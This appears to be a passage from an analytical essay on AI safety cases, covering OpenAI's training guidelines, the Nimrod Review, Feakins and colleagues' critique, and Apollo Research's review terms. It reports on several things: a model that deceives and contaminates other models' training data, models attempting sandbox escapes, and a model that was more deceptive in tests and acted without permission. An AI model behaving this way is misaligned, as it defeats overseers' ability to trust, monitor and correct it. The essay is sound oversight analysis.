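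Performance reviews that hold research leaders accountable for incidents could give them a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to argue afterwards that an incident wasn't serious. The effect depends largely on who decides what counts as an incident.

Ordinary rollback of a misaligned model doesn't undo its effects on other models, since it may have written their training data or graded their answers. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI also wants the training process to make all such uses easy to identify, so that the developer can remove their effects where necessary.

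Suppose model A writes 200,000 examples for training model B and grades model C's answers, and the developer later discovers that A has been deceptive. Shutting A down doesn't change B or C, and deleting the examples doesn't change B because it has already learned from them. The developer may have to return to a version of B from before it saw the examples and repeat the later training without them. It can do this only if it kept that version and a record of where every example came from. Even then, somebody has to check whether B had already produced data for a fourth model.

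After a serious incident, OpenAI wants researchers to look for the cause by repeating parts of training with particular elements changed or removed. According to 卜, the guidelines also call for the company to tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and, once the investigation ends, to publish its findings and the changes it has made.

Thezvi thinks the full list would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but still wouldn't be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. He also wants the company to treat attempted misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. This would fit the usual engineering distinction between a hazardous event and harm. A company that logs only successful escapes learns little about how often its models try to escape, which it needs to know to estimate how effective the sandbox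 is.

By 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from one stage to the next. That is progress since September, but the announcement doesn't show how well each guideline works in practice.

### Cases written to confirm safety

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan, is the standard warning about safety cases. Haddon-Cave concluded that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork to document this. He also criticised QinetiQ, the independent adviser, for supporting sign-off of the work without having read the manufacturer's reports.

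The safety case needed to cover how the aircraft might catch fire, whatever its safety record. An adviser also signed it, but hadn't read the reports and so provided no second check.

Haddon-Cave wanted shorter cases that people familiar with the aircraft would write and could easily understand. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that writers would look for danger. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, which were meant to replace safety cases. They therefore object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers read a risk case alongside each AI safety case. This is one of their weaker objections, because a document arguing that a system is dangerous can expose gaps whatever the history of the idea. The reviewers of DeepMind's case used counter-cases to good effect.

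AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power, aviation and other industries. Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that this justification works only if the researchers adopt those industries' methods and don't just borrow the name and reputation of safety cases.

The largest difference between AI safety cases and those for aircraft is timing. Aircraft engineers start with the hazards and make design decisions to reduce them. They also run tests, such as firing birds at engine parts, but a passed test is only one piece of the argument. In much of the AI work, the developer finishes a model, fails to find a dangerous ability or behaviour, and concludes that the model is safe to release. The argument hardly mentions the decisions that shaped the model, such as what to leave out of the training data. Feakins and colleagues fear that this leads to "paper safety",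 in which the case serves only to approve a decision the company has already made.

They have several related complaints:

- Some researchers propose a separate case for each stage, such as pretraining, which could hide problems that arise between stages.
- Others would turn successful arguments into fixed standards, although companies write safety cases partly because fixed rules don't suit unfamiliar systems.
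- One research agenda implies that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter only for less capable models. Feakins and colleagues think it more likely that a powerful, poorly understood model needs a careful organisation even more.
- A definition of harm that starts at billions of dollars can make a fault disappear from the analysis until it is catastrophic. A model with the wrong goal has the same fault whether the resulting damage is large or small.

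The first criticism is partly about emphasis. Buhl and colleagues explicitly include decisions to develop a system as well as to deploy it, and they count design, training, fine-tuning and safeguards as development. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on deployment but note that their framework could also help a developer decide whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge both points but consider the treatment too thin.

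A stronger reply is that an aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker blade changes the damage from a bird strike, but nobody can calculate how a change in the training data will affect a model's honesty in the tenth hour of a task. Until somebody can, developers will have to rely on tests of the finished model, however early they start writing the argument. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with frontier AI.

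Their own example starts from the goal that an AI system should not lead to catastrophic impact. It names two hazardous events (a model that deceptively appears aligned, and one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction) and divides the controls among development, deployment and later use. The example shows clearly how a safety argument can cover a system's whole life, but it can't show that any particular system meets the goal, because its evidence comes from existing research on various models.

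OpenAI's guidelines partly address the complaint about timing, because they call for the safety argument before and during training. But they cover only the training stage, which is the kind of division that Feakins and colleagues warn against. OpenAI could reduce this division by carrying the hazards and open questions from the training case into the cases for internal use and release.

According to Feakins and colleagues, another critic, Ryan Greenblatt, thinks safety cases themselves have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both could be right. Writing the argument down can reveal a missing step, but few people will want to find one after their company has spent months on a document that concludes the system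 is safe.

The best test is whether a safety case, or the evidence for it, ever leads a company to stop. OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is a relevant example. Thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that, in tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company didn't explain those results away. However, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since users wouldn't have liked the model. The example would be stronger if OpenAI had held back a model that customers wanted.

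David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left, doubts that more rules will be enough. He blames a culture that rushes from launch to launch, and he wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's complaint resembles Haddon-Cave's, because a rushed team can fill in every section of a safety case without reconsidering any of its views.

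Outside reviewers can help only if they are free to report bad news. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and thezvi describes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. These terms are considerably better than a private report with a company-approved summary, but an employee's warning could still stay inside the company if Apollo has no other evidence of it.
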